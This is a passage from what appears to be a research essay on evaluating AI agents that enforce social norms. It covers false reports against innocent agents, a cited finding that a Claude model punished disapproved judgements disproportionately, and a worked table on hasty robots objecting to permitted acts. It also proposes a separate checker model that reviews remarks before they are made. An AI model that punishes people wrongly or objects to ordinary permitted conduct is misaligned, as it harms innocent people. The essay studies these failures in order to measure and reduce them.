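The test should count mistakes by act as well as by agent, so that it catches false reports against agents that have broken a rule. Ye and Steinhardt classify an agent as bad for a whole run if it breaks a rule once, so removing it counts as a success even if the report that led to its removal was false. The results should also include the number of different innocent agents punished, because ten mistakes against one agent are a different problem from ten mistakes spread across ten agents.

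People have to decide which acts are violations, and their answers depend on how the question is worded. Hadfield describes an experiment in which some people said whether an outfit had short sleeves, while others said whether it broke a rule against short sleeves. The second group was less likely to say yes. The panel should therefore judge whether an act breaks the rule, because that is the question the enforcer faces.

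A test of proportionality needs violations of varying seriousness and a range of possible responses. Liu and colleagues varied the split of the money, so they could see how poorly four older models matched punishment to the offence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a more extreme pattern, in which a Claude model gave exactly 0 cents to everyone whose judgement it disapproved of and exactly 15 cents to everyone else, while GPT-4o consistently gave 15 cents to both groups. But these results compare only one kind of disapproved judgement with an approved one, so they can't show whether Claude would have given a milder offender 10 cents.

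Small changes to a test or a model can change the results. Liu and colleagues found that most of their models punished more when asked to rate their own emotions, so a test should not ask for such ratings unless the agent will be asked for them in use. Teo found that compressing a small model to 4 bits per number changed its average answer in a guessing game from about 39 to 0.9. Developers should test the exact version they plan to release, with several wordings of the instructions.

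### Testing new norms and separate training

Tests should include norms that the agents have not encountered in training. Some violations should leave a visible mark, and others should require the agent to judge the act itself. Some members of the group should also have habits that nobody enforces. Copying such a habit is a minor compliance error, but punishing somebody who lacks it is wrongful.

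The norm should change halfway through the test. In some runs, a recognised authority would announce the change, and in others, someone without authority would announce a false change. The results would show how long an agent keeps punishing people under a rule that has ended, and whether someone without authority can get it to punish people under a rule that doesn't exist.

To find out whether enforcement and compliance skills are linked, developers should vary training in one while keeping training in the other the same. For example, two copies of a model could each train on 10,000 examples of compliance. One would also train on 10,000 examples of enforcement, and the other on 10,000 examples of an unrelated task of similar difficulty. If the first copy then complied better with new norms, the enforcement training would have helped. A second pair would test the reverse effect, with the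 same enforcement training but different compliance training. Each comparison needs several training runs per copy, because single runs could differ by chance, as may have happened in NormGym.

The training environment should also stay the same. Enforcers that no longer learn should impose the sanctions while an agent learns to comply, and programmed violators should break the rules at a fixed rate while the agent learns to enforce. Otherwise, one copy might improve just because it received clearer sanctions or had more violators to practise on.

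If an agent decides separately whether to obey and whether to enforce, a developer could also freeze the part that decides whether to obey, train the agent only on enforcement, and measure compliance again. Any change in compliance would have to come through the model of the norms that both decisions share. If the developer repeated the test with that model frozen too, compliance should stay the same.

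### Two agents with equal compliance

Suppose two office robots both complete 95 of 100 tests without breaking a rule and object to 90 per cent of the violations they see. The careful robot also objects to 0.1 per cent of permitted acts, while the hasty robot objects to 2 per cent. A compliance test can't distinguish them, and objecting to 2 per cent of permitted acts sounds like a low error rate.

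In the earlier example, a justified remark about queue-jumping left the office 3 points better off, because it preserved an orderly queue worth 10 points and caused 7 points of awkwardness and embarrassment. Suppose a robot's remarks have the same effects. A mistaken remark then does 7 points of harm and no good, so more than 70 per cent of the robot's remarks have to be right for it to do more good than harm. The table shows the results over 10,000 acts.

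| Share of acts that are violations | Justified remarks by each robot | Mistaken remarks, careful robot | Mistaken remarks, hasty robot | Effect of careful robot (points) | Effect of hasty robot (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 5 | 100 | +13,465 | +12,800 |
| 10% | 900 | 9 | 180 | +2,637 | +1,440 |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 198 | +200 | −1,116 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 200 | −43 | −1,373 |

When half of all acts are violations, as in the judgment test in NormGym, the hasty robot is right in about 98 per cent of its remarks and looks nearly as good as the careful one. When one act in 100 is a violation, only 31 per cent of the hasty robot's remarks are right, and the office would be better off with a robot that never objected. At one in 1,000, even the careful robot does slightly more harm than good. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations don't test for this problem, because half of their agents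 were bad. Developers should report results at the violation rate they expect where the agent will work, or at several rates if they don't know what to expect.

Establishing a low error rate also takes a lot of testing. When 1 per cent of acts are violations, a robot that catches 90 per cent of them is worth having only if it objects to fewer than about 0.4 per cent of permitted acts. To be 95 per cent confident that the robot meets this limit, a developer would have to test it on about 770 permitted acts and find no mistakes.

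A useful enforcer can become harmful once it has reduced violations. With either robot, someone who jumps the queue is far more likely to hear a remark than someone who doesn't, so both give people nearly the same reason to wait their turn. Suppose the hasty robot arrives when 10 per cent of acts are violations and reduces them to 1 per cent. Its remarks did good at first, but most are now mistakes. It would need to become more cautious as people's behaviour improved.

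A checker that reviews the robot's remarks before it makes them would also help. Suppose the checker approves 90 per cent of justified remarks and blocks 90 per cent of mistaken ones. When 1 per cent of acts are violations, the hasty robot would then make 81 justified remarks and about 20 mistaken ones, and its effect would rise from −1,116 points to +103. This assumes that the checker doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the robot, so a second copy of the same model would probably be a poor choice.
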